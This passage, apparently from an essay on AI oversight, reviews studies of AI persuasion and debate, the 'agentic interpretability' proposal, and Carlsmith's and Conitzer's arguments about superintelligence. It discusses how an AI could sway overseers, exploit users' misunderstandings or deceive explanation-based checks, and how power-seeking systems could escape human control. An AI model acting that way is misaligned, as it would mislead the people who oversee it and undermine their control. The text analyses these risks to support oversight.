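When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an effect that takes months to fade could still sway someone who has to approve an AI's plan the same afternoon.

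Unlike persuasion alone, a good explanation lets people work out something new. Researchers tested for this by giving new puzzles to the grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's moves. Carro and colleagues ran a similar test, asking some people a different question from the one they had seen debated. These people answered correctly 58% of the time, which suggests that the debate taught them something about the topic, but the result was not significantly better than guessing. An overseer could test an AI's explanation the same way, provided somebody could write the second question and knew the answer.

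### Agentic interpretability

An AI could also try to teach people how it thinks. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should talk with its user at length, keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The user would gradually understand the model better. Tao's use of a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample came close to this, although he was trying to understand mathematics, not the chatbot.

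They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary chess tutor for a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. The tutor would choose an idea slightly beyond what the player could learn alone, give it a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer questions. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had only its moves to study, so such a tutor might have helped with the concept that one of them failed to learn.

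Kim and colleagues describe a programme and report no experiments. They expect the method to be hard to evaluate because conversations will vary with each user's replies. The method also depends on a cooperative model, because a model that knows exactly what a user misunderstands can exploit the mistake as easily as correct it. Kim and colleagues accept that the method may be a poor choice for a model that deceives people successfully, and that inspecting the network directly may suit high-stakes cases better.

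They do suggest combining the two by having researchers alter part of the network while the model explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A dishonest model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for overseers, because it gives them a way to catch false explanations without relying on the model's honesty.

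Kim and colleagues wanted researchers to start while models were mostly cooperative and their knowledge was mostly not superhuman. A year later, the condition about knowledge was already becoming less true in mathematics.

### From incomprehensible to dangerous

If people could know nothing about a superintelligence, including what it wanted and what effects it would have, they would have no reason to expect either a disaster or a golden age. Yet people often go from saying that nobody could understand a superintelligence to saying that it would be dangerous.

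People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so almost any large change to the world may well harm them. But to expect harm from a superintelligence for this reason, we have to assume that it would make large changes. People who avoid unfamiliar mushrooms also rely on the knowledge that some mushrooms are poisonous.

Carlsmith's argument for danger depends on several predictions. He expects capable planning systems to become possible by 2070 and people to have strong incentives to build them. The other predictions are that safe systems will be harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power, and that humanity will permanently lose control, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of all this at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

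He expects such systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to win an election can both use more money. If that reasoning applies to a superintelligence, people already know something important about its behavior. The difficulty of understanding it matters for oversight, because people who can't foresee its options will find it harder to make it safe or to notice that it isn't.

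So a better premise for a warning than "completely unknowable" is that people might know roughly what an AI is aiming at without knowing how it will get there. An ant that knew only that humans enjoy killing anteaters could have predicted that many anteaters would die, and seen this as good news, without knowing how humans would kill them.

Arguments for safety also depend on assumptions about the AI. Conitzer suggests that people might feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong (moral realism). A superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover those facts, and it might then act on them. Both are predictions about a mind that is supposed to be beyond understanding. The second is especially doubtful, since people often know what is right and do something else.

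Even a superintelligence that always did the right thing might not do what people want. Conitzer imagines that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard, a plan that people would easily understand.
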